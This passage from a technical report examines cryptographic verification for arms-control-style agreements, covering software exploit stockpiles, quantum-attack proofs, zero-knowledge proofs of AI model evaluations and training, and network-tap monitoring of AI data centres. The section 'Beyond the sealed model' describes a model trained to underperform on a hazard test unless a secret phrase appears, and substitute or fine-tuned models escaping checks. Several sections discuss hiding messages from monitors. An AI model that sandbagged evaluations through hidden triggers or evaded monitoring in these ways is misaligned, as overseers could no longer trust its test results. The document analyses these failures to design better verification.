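The entries are a bigger obstacle than speed, because two experts who find the same flaw may describe it differently. One may name the function that writes outside its memory area, and the other may name the function that should have checked the length. Commercial programs often ship without their function names, so each side would have to invent its own. If two experts have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each of an identifier's three parts, their identifiers match only about half the time.

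A more detailed identifier would cause more missed matches, while a vaguer one would cause false matches between different flaws. Reinhold and colleagues prefer missed matches because a state that gave up a unique exploit by mistake would soon leave the system. They do not settle whether experts would produce matching identifiers in practice.

A state can also enter guesses. If one matches, the state learns the location and type of a flaw in a rival's stockpile and can repair its own computers. The rival also sees the match and may give up an exploit that nobody else had. Reinhold and colleagues discuss such guesses for the blockchain prototype, but secure computation doesn't prevent them, because it hides the entries without checking that they are real. It does make blind searches slow: at 1,000 entries a day, trying the 50 million combinations in the earlier example would take 137 years.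 But a state that suspects 50 functions and 20 classes of weakness could test every combination in a single run. A treaty could cap the number of entries each state may make. Since no state can withdraw an entry, wrong guesses would permanently use up part of that quota.

Finally, a state can leave out its best exploits. If two states share 30 flaws and each independently picks two thirds of its stock to enter, the system finds only about 13 of the 30. The flaws it misses are likely to be the most dangerous, and inspectors have no way to find them. ExTRUST therefore can't verify a limit on stockpiles. It can help states that already want to give up some exploits, though a match might prompt a state to use an exploit before it becomes worthless.

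### Proving that a program has a flaw

States could prevent guesses by demanding proof that each entry is a real flaw. Software for such proofs exists. Both sides have the program being tested, and the prover keeps secret an input, such as an image file, that triggers the flaw. The prover then shows in zero knowledge that some input makes the program break a stated safety rule within a stated number of steps.

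*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to prove that a program has a vulnerability without revealing the input that triggers it. The method translates the program into instructions for a simplified processor, then proves that each processor state follows correctly from the previous one, starting from the secret input. If the program breaks the rule being checked, for example by writing outside its reserved memory, the processor sets a marker. The verifier learns that the run was valid and ended with the marker set.

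The method was tested on three flaws that the software's makers had already repaired. The proof took less than four minutes for a flaw in GRIT, a small image converter, and 82 minutes for one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. For Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had let outsiders read other users' data from a server's memory, the proof took almost 37 hours and 460 GB of communication. These times are short enough to prove a few important claims, but not a stockpile of hundreds.

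The statement being proved also leaks information, because it names the program and the type of error and sets an upper limit on the number of steps. A government that learns of a memory error in its mail server can search the code or switch to another product. To check entries in ExTRUST, the proof would have to hide even the program's name. Cuéllar and colleagues mention an earlier technique for proving that one of many pieces of code is faulty without revealing which one, but its developers tested it only on pieces of up to 50 lines.

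Proving that a flaw exists also doesn't prove that it can be used against a rival. The proof covers one version of a program on a simulated machine, but the rival may run another version or keep the machine off the internet. This gap is much smaller for smart contracts, because their code and the rules for executing it are public. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how someone who finds a flaw could prove that a secret series of transactions would drain a contract of its money, while revealing only the contract's state before and after. A valid proof would mean that the same transactions work on the real blockchain. A proof about a military network can't give this certainty, because the network's owner keeps its configuration secret.

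### Google's proof about a quantum attack

The same approach can show how much computing power an attack would need. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, passports and most cryptocurrencies. Like Pedersen's commitments, it relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, so a large enough quantum computer could break it. No such computer exists yet, so defenders need to know how large it would have to be.

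In March 2026, researchers at Google and their partners announced a much more efficient design. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time. A second version needs 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The team had published earlier designs in full, but it withheld these circuits because criminals or hostile states might use them. It still wanted the owners of vulnerable systems to believe the numbers. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says that the company engaged with the US government before publishing.

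The team proved a statement about the most expensive step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses. For the first version, the statement is that the team has a circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates that performs this addition correctly on 9,024 test inputs. The complete attack repeats the step 28 times, with about 200,000 extra gates each time:

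28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million,

which is within the announced limit of 90 million.

The circuit has to be right only most of the time, because an error rate of 1% would make the attack fail at most 1% of the time. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, it would pass all the tests with a probability of at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

About 1,400 tests would reduce this probability to one in a million, which would be enough if a verifier chose the inputs. In a succinct proof there is no verifier to ask, so the program derives the inputs from the circuit. A cheating prover could then alter a bad circuit slightly, get new test inputs and try again, millions of times if necessary. The probability therefore has to be small enough that even this search is very unlikely to succeed.

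Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, considers this a reasonable use of zero-knowledge proofs but notes that the proof covers only the circuit for one step. Babbush and colleagues also estimate that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could carry out the attack in minutes, but that estimate depends on assumptions about future hardware. They point out that their proof system uses elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind they describe could forge the proof.

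### A forged proof and a short-lived secret

About two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that appeared to beat Google's. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a circuit that was counted as using 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although it actually used about six million Toffoli gates. Errors in Google's checking program let Trail of Bits hide gates from the counter and use operations that no quantum computer can perform, so the forged proof passed the original verification. Google corrected the program, and its own result stands.

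The figure of 2⁻¹³⁰ was correct, but it covered only the mathematics of the test. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. Errors in these layers are common. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws, all since fixed, in the kind of general-purpose proof software that Google used. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) warns that an error in the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can lead to a valid proof about a different program from the one the developer wrote. It also describes a September 2026 theft of about $1.9 million from the payment system Payy through a bug in the underlying proof system.

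Trail of Bits found the errors because Google had published its checking program. Rival states would need the same access, but a state that found an error might keep it secret and use it to forge its own proofs. Each side would therefore want to write its own checking program and accept a claim only if it passed both programs.

Google's secret did not last long either, because by June a researcher at the French institute Inria had published a comparable design in full. That design, published in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's circuits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) presented results from an open competition, including a point addition circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates, fewer of both than Google had reported. *How Small Can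 a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) lists a complete design with 1,380 qubits and 28 million gates, found by AI agents searching under human direction.

Gidney, a member of Google's team, writes on his blog that the team had not expected the secret to last the year, because the same techniques improve many other circuits. The announcement may also have helped Schrottenloher, who took the overall structure from the paper by Babbush and colleagues. They acknowledge that their statement reveals two features of the design, which they consider unsurprising. Competitors learn from even a perfect proof that a goal is achievable and roughly how good the solution is. A state that proves it has a secret exploit would reveal the same information, and no cryptography can prevent that.

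### The December 2026 announcement

Anthropic and OpenAI instead told the US government first about the weaknesses they announced on 5 December 2026, and consulted it on what to disclose. On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). In their own statement, Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

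The companies could tell the government more by briefing it in confidence than by giving it a zero-knowledge proof, because experts who see a method can judge which systems it endangers and how much further it might go. Everyone else had to rely on the word of the companies and the agencies. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He adds that people were confusing the secret findings with separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. The confusion was wide enough that experts had to point out that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

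A proof could have given outsiders, including governments that have no reason to believe an American agency, a precise claim to check. If the attack needs few enough computing resources to run, the companies could have solved a challenge set by an outsider, such as recovering the secret key for a newly generated public key. If it needs too many, they could have proved, as Google did, that a hidden procedure needs less than a stated amount of computing resources. Their statement also contains no cryptographic commitment to their full write-up, which they could have published without naming the algorithm. Opening the commitment later would have shown what they knew on 5 December.

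Any useful proof would have had to say which problem the companies could solve, and they evidently considered even that too dangerous. Google could name its target because everyone already knew that quantum computers threaten elliptic curves and because nobody can build the necessary machine yet. But a weakness that works on ordinary computers might be usable as soon as someone rediscovers it, and system owners need months or years to replace the affected cryptography. The prover might also be able to forge the proof if the weaknesses affect the cryptography behind it, and outsiders who don't know which algorithms are weak can't rule this out. A proof based only on hash functions would reduce this risk but would not remove it until the companies said that hash functions are safe.

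A proof also cannot establish some of the most important claims. The companies describe the post-quantum standards as unaffected, and a proof could show that one particular attack fails against those standards, but it could not rule out related attacks. It also could not show that the companies have kept their methods secure, or that no other laboratory or government has already found the same weaknesses.

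## Cryptographic proofs about AI models and their training

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer will not hand them to an inspector from a rival state. The rival may still need to know whether the model could, for example, help someone make a pathogen. If the rival can't run the model, it has to rely on the developer's published test results, which the developer could easily fabricate.

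Suppose two states agree not to deploy models that do well on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The test D has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the limit t is 300 correct answers. (Guessing gives about 250.) One state seals its model in a commitment C and claims that the model stays within the limit. It has to prove this statement:

There exist weights W and a random value r such that C = Commit(W, r) and score(W, D) ≤ t.

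Both states know C, D and t, but only the prover knows W and r. Anyone who had W and r could check the statement by running the test, so the statement belongs to the class NP and has a zero-knowledge proof. But the proof takes a lot of computing power to produce, because it has to cover the whole test, and a large model performs billions of operations for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads.

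In the *zkLLMPoT* protocol (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the verifier fixes the scoring rule, then the prover hands over the commitment, and then the verifier chooses the questions. This order matters because a prover who knew the questions before committing could train the model to fail exactly those. The prover sees the questions during the test, so the next model needs new ones.

The random value r hides the model's identity. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design that publishes a plain hash of the weights. A rival with a stolen copy of a model could hash it and find out whether it is the one under test. South and colleagues also warn that the simplest way to publish the results reveals every answer, which others could use to train an imitation. A further proof can combine the answers and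 reveal only the total. South and colleagues' system still reveals the model's general architecture, and Liang and colleagues assume that both sides know it.

### Turning a network into equations

In a simple neural network, each neuron computes

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where the aᵢ are the outputs of the previous layer, the wᵢⱼ are weights, and φ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Language models are more complicated, but weighted sums and nonlinear functions still account for most of the work.

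The usual proof systems work with integers and with equations that use only addition and multiplication, and they keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. The prover therefore first converts the model to integers, for example by multiplying every weight by 256 and rounding, so that 0.37 becomes 95.

Weighted sums take little computation to prove because a verifier can check many of them at once. Suppose a layer multiplies two n × n matrices A and B, and the prover claims that the result is M. Repeating the calculation takes about n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list of n numbers, x, and compare A(Bx) with Mx, which takes about 3n². If M is wrong, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/p. For n = 4,096, this check takes less than a thousandth as many multiplications. Proof systems for AI use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which also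 works when the matrices are sealed. It reduces a claim about a whole layer to a claim about a single value at a random point, then works backwards from the model's output to the input and the sealed weights.

Nonlinear functions don't fit this method. For example, no short formula made of additions and multiplications can test whether a number is negative. The prover can supply the number's binary digits and prove that each digit b is 0 or 1 by showing that b(b − 1) = 0, but this adds at least 24 equations for a 24-digit number. Newer systems instead prove that every input-output pair in the computation appears in a public table of permitted pairs. Proofs are still slow for softmax, a function that language models use to weight the influence of tokens on one another, because it involves exponentials and a division, and the number of values grows with the square of the text's length. In benchmarks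 by Liang and colleagues on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving took 41 to 59 seconds, and softmax accounted for 56% to 64% of that time. The main weighted sums outside the attention step took only 4 to 6 seconds.

Rounding causes a different problem because AI chips round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order can depend on the chip's software and on how many requests it handles at once. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that one changed token alters every token after it. The prover therefore has to define an integer version of the model in which every rounding step has only one possible result.

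The system must also prove that no intermediate value is too large. If the prime p were 23, a sum of 30 would look the same as 7, and a cheating prover could exploit this. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, but a single weighted sum in a large model can reach half a billion, so the system must prove limits on values throughout the computation.

The integer version is less accurate. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, and found that the same next token was ranked most likely in both versions at 86.3% of positions. The loss was smaller on ordinary tests of two related models, at most 1.6 percentage points on a broad multiple-choice exam. For a hazard claim, the error favours the prover, who could choose a conversion that damages the model's knowledge of biology and keep using the original. The treaty would therefore have to require the state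 to use the integer version in place of the original. That requirement seems bearable, since Solberg's version generates text about as fast as a common 8-bit format for a single user, and at 79% of its speed for 32 users.

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, instead allow both the prover and the verifier to round. Their verifier always accepts an honest prover's result if it is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact answer, and almost always rejects a result more than a larger distance Δ away. The work is theoretical so far. It covers computations made of additions and multiplications, so a prover would first have to approximate functions such as softmax.

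### From small networks to 400 billion parameters

South and colleagues first demonstrated proofs of test results for many kinds of model. They used the ezkl toolkit on image classifiers, simple statistical models and small language models. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), the largest model for ezkl had about 250,000 parameters. ZKML, another system of that time, took about an hour to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters.

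In the same year, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM handled a model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) reports that it took 986 seconds to commit to the model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a slower result of about 25 minutes for 32 layers, on different hardware and with a revised version of the software. *DiFR* also cites an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days to prove and 23 days for the commitments. That estimate is too pessimistic for current methods, because a prover can commit to the weights once, generate the reply normally, and then prove all its tokens in a single pass.

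The best recent systems are much faster:

| System | Parameters | Computation | Proving time | Weights stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | 81 million | one pass | about 1 hour | yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | one pass | 803 s | yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 size | one pass | about 22 s, without a graphics chip | yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | one token after a 1,024-token text | 58.8 s | yes |

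The third of these comes from *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic presented its open-source prototype, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) as a possible way to help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The time in the table comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different verification method that shares the model's name. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times relative to running the model. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times.

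These speeds would make the biology test practical. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip when it handles 24 texts together, so a thousand questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours. The prover would need an additional proof to add up the scores and hide the individual answers.

Tests with long written answers are harder to verify. FlashProve does not check the random choices a model makes when it writes, and Solberg points out that it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. In a hazard test, a state could cut off each answer just before the dangerous part. Sable checks both the random choices and the point where the reply ends, but it is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover them. A state that took the 1,000-question test with a separate proof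 for each question would expose its model after about 19 rounds. FlashProve's commitment also has a limit, but it is 688,127 batches.

Liang and colleagues' protocol fits the hazard claim most closely, since it keeps the weights secret and lets the verifier choose the questions after the commitment. They estimate that proving a 512-token evaluation of a 13-billion-parameter model would take 131 seconds, with verification in less than half a second. They added up timings for separate operations on artificial data to get the 131-second figure, so it is weaker evidence than a complete run would be.

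The commitments of Liang and colleagues rely on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge their proofs. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions instead. Anthropic's team and its partners proved the main properties of the FlashProve protocol in the proof-checking language Lean, but they only tested the programs that implement it. Trail of Bits produced a forged proof against Google's quantum claim by exploiting errors in a program of this kind, so rival states would still want to examine the code.

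### Checking only part of the computation

Checking a random sample avoids most of the work of verification. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for randomly selected layers of a model and reports a single test, on Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Before the selection, the prover seals the values that pass between layers. To make a false answer look right, it has to falsify at least one layer. If the verifier picks 8 of the 80 layers at random, it has a 10% chance of detecting a single false one. The chance of catching a state rises with the number of answers it falsifies. A state that falsified 44 answers would have a 99% chance of being caught, but one that needed to falsify only ten to get below the limit would have a 65% chance.

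Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, go further and avoid proofs of whole layers. Their method, published in March 2026, works as follows:

1. The prover runs the model and seals the output of every neuron in a Merkle tree.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer.
3. The prover opens that neuron's value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
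4. The verifier recalculates the neuron's value from these numbers.
5. The verifier picks one of the neurons that feed into it and repeats the check, until the path reaches the input.

Checking a path back to the input works better than checking isolated neurons, because two models can behave almost identically in early layers and differ only in later ones. Anchuri and colleagues experimented with image classifiers and the language model Llama-2-7B. They report that producing a proof takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof, though their proofs are somewhat larger.

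In return, the method gives up most of the soundness of a full proof. Sable accepts a false result with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰³, whatever the prover does. Anchuri and colleagues establish only that the verifier can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one, and their evidence is experimental. In their tests, the check never missed a very different model, and several deliberate attempts to construct false values also failed, but a better attack may exist. If a prover falsified one neuron in a simple network with 4,096 neurons per layer and calculated everything after it correctly, only one value would be inconsistent. A random path would cross that value about once in 4,096 attempts, so 1,000 paths would find it only 22% of the time.

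Anchuri and colleagues consider their method suitable for audits with many queries and for providers who would face penalties if caught. A state hiding a dangerous capability has more reason than a commercial provider to look for a clever attack. The method is also not zero-knowledge, since each path reveals thousands of weights, so for now it suits models whose weights both sides are allowed to see.

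### Proofs of training

A treaty might limit how states train models as well as what the finished models can do. Training repeats one step many times. The model makes predictions on a batch of examples, the software calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and an optimiser adjusts the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, gₜ),

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps and gₜ for the calculated corrections. A full proof of training starts from a sealed data set and sealed initial weights, and shows that the agreed steps lead to the sealed final weights.

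Such a proof can show how much computing power the run used, which is the number of steps multiplied by the number of operations in each. The sealed data set also lets the prover answer later questions about its contents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that lets an auditor request the result of any agreed function of the data and weights. The prover must also account for the initial weights, because a state could begin the declared run with weights from an earlier secret run. The state could avoid this suspicion by generating the initial weights from a random number that its rival supplies.

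The published systems handle only small models or small parts of training. Liang and colleagues compare several of them. A 2023 system took ten minutes to prove the training of a simple statistical model with about 1,000 parameters, after an hour spent on the commitment. Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and ZkAudit needs 328 seconds for one with 3.5 million. VeriLoRA handles models with up to 13 billion parameters at about 250 seconds per step, but it covers only fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

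Frontier training is far larger. Training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 chips. Proving a million steps one after another at VeriLoRA's speed would take almost eight years, and each step of a frontier run involves a much larger calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. Progress with finished models suggests this estimate may be too high. At FlashProve's overhead, proving the $100 million run would cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion, but nobody has shown that training can be proved at that rate.

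Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to reduce the overhead during training to between 2% and 10% by proving only a sample of the steps. The developer seals its data, architecture and initial weights beforehand and publishes hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds. An auditor later picks steps at random, and the developer repeats them and proves that the results match the hashes and the agreed procedure. Independent records of network traffic would make it harder to fabricate a training run. The proof would cover the chips' actual rounding, so the developer would not need an integer version. It would also keep the architecture secret.

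This system is still a design with targets. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a usable prototype would take about 36 months. Their first version would exclude reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and models that use only part of their weights for each token, such as Llama 4 Maverick. Many leading models fall under at least one of these exclusions.

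Sampling also supports some claims better than others. If a developer falsified 1% of a million steps, 300 random checks would reveal it 95% of the time. That is useful for a claim about total computing power, where a large lie requires many false steps. But a developer could, at a single step, swap in weights from a secret run and then continue honestly. Only that step would be false, and 300 checks would find it about once in 3,300 attempts. A claim that the developer never used certain data therefore needs a proof of every step, or some other way to detect such a jump.

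Liang and colleagues test only the finished model, which avoids the work of proving how it was trained. Their proof takes the same time however long the training lasted, but it gives no evidence about the data or computing power used to train the model.

### Claims that depend on people or laboratories

The biology test has an answer key, so a program can score it. Other hazard tests require an expert to judge whether a model's instructions would work, or a laboratory to try them. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether a prover can convince a verifier in these cases without revealing the secret data.

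They represent the expert or laboratory as an oracle f, a source that answers questions but that the proof cannot reproduce as a calculation. A public procedure K checks a claim x with the help of secret data w and the oracle, and accepts if

Kᶠ(x, w) = 1.

The prover knows w, and both sides may query the oracle. In one example, a fitness-for-work assessment, w is an employee's medical file and f is a physician's judgement. In another, w is the structure of a new drug and f is a laboratory test.

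Their main theorem is that no general method exists. For some procedures, every protocol that convinces the verifier also reveals w, even if the verifier may run for much longer than the procedure. The proof uses a table of random bits with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. Each row can represent a molecule and each column a test, with 0 for a pass. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test, and w is the label of that molecule's row.

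The claim is false for about 37% of such tables, because they have no row of zeros. A cheating prover can then pick a row at random and run the honest prover's program as if that row contained only zeros. If the verifier never looks up that row in the real table, everything it sees is consistent with a true claim, and it accepts. A verifier that rejects false claims must therefore look up that row, which requires knowing the secret label.

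The same conclusion holds for debate, a method of AI oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only one knows it, the other system and the judge can be treated as a single verifier, and the theorem applies again.

The theorem does not rule out every particular claim, since its example depends on random answers with no pattern. It also assumes that the verifier must state a question to ask it, so it does not contradict the nuclear protocols with preloaded detectors, in which inspectors have a hidden object measured without knowing its design.

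Chiesa and colleagues show that digital signatures solve the problem. The expert or laboratory signs each question together with its answer. The prover keeps these records secret and proves in zero knowledge that it has a complete set of validly signed records and that the procedure accepts them. The verifier doesn't need to consult the expert or laboratory. The method requires only a secure hash function besides the signatures.

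In a hazard test, the expert would sign a grade for each written answer. The state would then prove that the answers came from the sealed model and that the grades add up to at most t. The expert would see the answers but not the weights. Both states must trust the expert to grade honestly and keep the answers confidential, which reintroduces, in a limited form, the trusted third party that zero-knowledge proofs were meant to replace. The states could agree to use an AI model as the grader instead. The proof could then cover the grading too, but proving a second model's work would take more computation, and the result would depend on how well that model recognises dangerous answers.

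### Beyond the sealed model

The original statement is only that some set of weights scores at most 300. A network with random weights would satisfy it, getting about 250 questions right by chance, so a state could seal a useless model and pass the test. The rival should also demand proof that the same sealed model does well on a test of general ability, or that it came from a known training run.

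The rival would still have to check that the state uses this model. South and colleagues suggest that users challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from the model with the published hash. The provider can answer at once and produce the proof later. If it used another model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would reveal this 95% of the time. This works for a public chatbot, whose users have the answers. But a military model's answers stay inside the government, so the rival has nothing to challenge. It would need evidence from the computers running the model, such as repeated calculations and network records.

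A low score may also understate the danger. A developer can train a model to answer biology questions at random unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The developer can do this before seeing the test, so requiring it to commit to the model first does not prevent the deception. An inspector with access to the weights might find signs of it, but a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights. A secure enclave would let the inspector try its own secret questions, though the inspector could still miss the phrase.

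The state could also remove the restriction later with a little fine-tuning. The rival could therefore ask the state to fine-tune the sealed model on biology data that the rival supplies, prove each step, and then prove the resulting model's score. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a thousand steps for a model with 13 billion parameters would take almost three days. The new score would be a better estimate of what the model can do, but other data or a longer run might raise it further.

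A proof about one commitment cannot show that the state has no other models. Weights fit on a few storage drives, so inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden copy by searching. Training and running a large model requires thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide. A limit on all of a state's models would therefore depend on accounting for its chips and the work they do.

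## Checking the declared work of AI data centres

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every large training run and to keep each one below 10²⁷ operations. The verifier then has to check that each declared computation happened as described, that it stayed within the limit, and that the data centre's chips ran nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in the same way and adds a fourth task, finding undeclared data centres.

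A zero-knowledge proof of training could in principle answer the first two questions, but not the third. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the declared run uses 70,000 of them, even a perfect proof of that run leaves 30,000 chips unaccounted for, which is more than the 16,384 Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes to answer all three questions from records of the data centre's network traffic. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the design in 2026 as a draft for criticism. Devices on the data centre's cables hash everything that enters or leaves, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The verifier later picks some of them at random, and the prover (the state that operates the data centre) hands the matching data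 to a sealed facility on the site. Computers there repeat the computation and release only a verdict.

### From one request to a verdict

The design divides the data centre into groups of chips, called pods, whose only connection to the outside is through monitored cables. Each cable has a network tap, a device that copies the passing traffic. Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot that runs in one of these pods. Answering it is an example of inference, which means running a finished model as opposed to training one. The check then proceeds as follows:

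1. The question enters the pod through the monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. To the tap, both are part of one stream of bytes that also contains logins, file transfers and other users' requests.
2. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and sends out only the hashes.
3. Both sides receive the same hashes, store them and note when they arrived. The prover also recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
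4. The prover keeps the readable data, along with a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request or file.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks hashes at random, including one that covers this request, and sends its choice into the sealed facility over a one-way link.
6. The prover supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
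7. Inside the facility, the prover, the verifier and a third party each have their own computer. Each computer checks the data against the recorded hashes, reassembles the request, runs the declared model on it and compares the result with the recorded answer.
8. Each computer then applies the agreed rule, for example by checking that the model is on a list of approved models.
9. If the computers agree, the verdict goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it need contain only the hashes that passed.

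The seventh step answers the first question, and the eighth answers the second. The answer to the third is less direct. A prover could still run undeclared work inside the pod, but the results would have to leave through the monitored cable, where they would appear as traffic that no declared computation explains. Repeating the declared work also shows how much chip time it needed, and therefore how much was left for other work.

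A check can fail in three ways. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, the check fails outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, either the declaration was false or there was a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. If the computers in the facility produce conflicting results, no verdict leaves the facility, and the conflict needs an explanation.

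The verifier needs few checks. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all the records are false, however many there are.

The scheme suits inference better than training. A pod of a few hundred chips can answer requests by itself, and the traffic at its edge is modest. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so either the monitored boundary would have to enclose all of them or the taps would have to cover the much faster cables between them. Researchers are still studying whether taps can work on those cables at a realistic cost.

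### Why no chip needs the trust of both sides

Cankaya advises against trying to design one monitoring chip that both states trust, although that would be a simpler plan. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no components and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

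The only parts of his design that both sides must trust contain no electronics. An optical splitter, for example, is made of glass fibres fused together so that light from one fibre continues down two. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, and either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice. Every chip in the system belongs to one side, and the other side checks everything the chip sends.

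The verifier relies on the tap to hash the traffic correctly, but the tap reads the prover's secrets, so the prover must be sure that it doesn't leak them. The tap's only output is a fibre, and a splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of every bit. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light, so the prover's own equipment receives the signal and resends it on a regular schedule. That equipment could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the resent signal to the tap for comparison. This arrangement eases the dispute over who supplies the equipment, which has held back information barriers for warheads.

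*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the tap in more detail, as part of a gateway between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway also has to use random numbers to overwrite certain parts of each packet that could otherwise carry hidden messages. If either side chose these numbers, it could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the prover committed to 0110 and the verifier to 1010, the gateway uses 1100. Neither side can control the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

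The sealed facility has a harder task, since repeating a large model's computation takes powerful chips that are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Cankaya proposes splitting the work between an ordinary AI chip and a small, simple computer that the verifier trusts. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so even a sabotaged chip can't fake a match. The small computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed answer.

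Some information could still leak. The verifier's computer could deliberately disagree with the others, which would block the verdict and so convey one bit. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate. Leaks matter more here than elsewhere in the data centre because the verifier's machines handle model weights and customers' data. But the facility could be as small as three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

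The design depends on physical security, because a hidden cable or radio link could let a pod's traffic bypass the tap. Each site would need guards, cameras and sensors, and inspectors would have to check the wiring. The design therefore shifts much of the verification work from chips, which states can't inspect reliably, to buildings and cables, which are easier to inspect.

### Traffic, storage and cost

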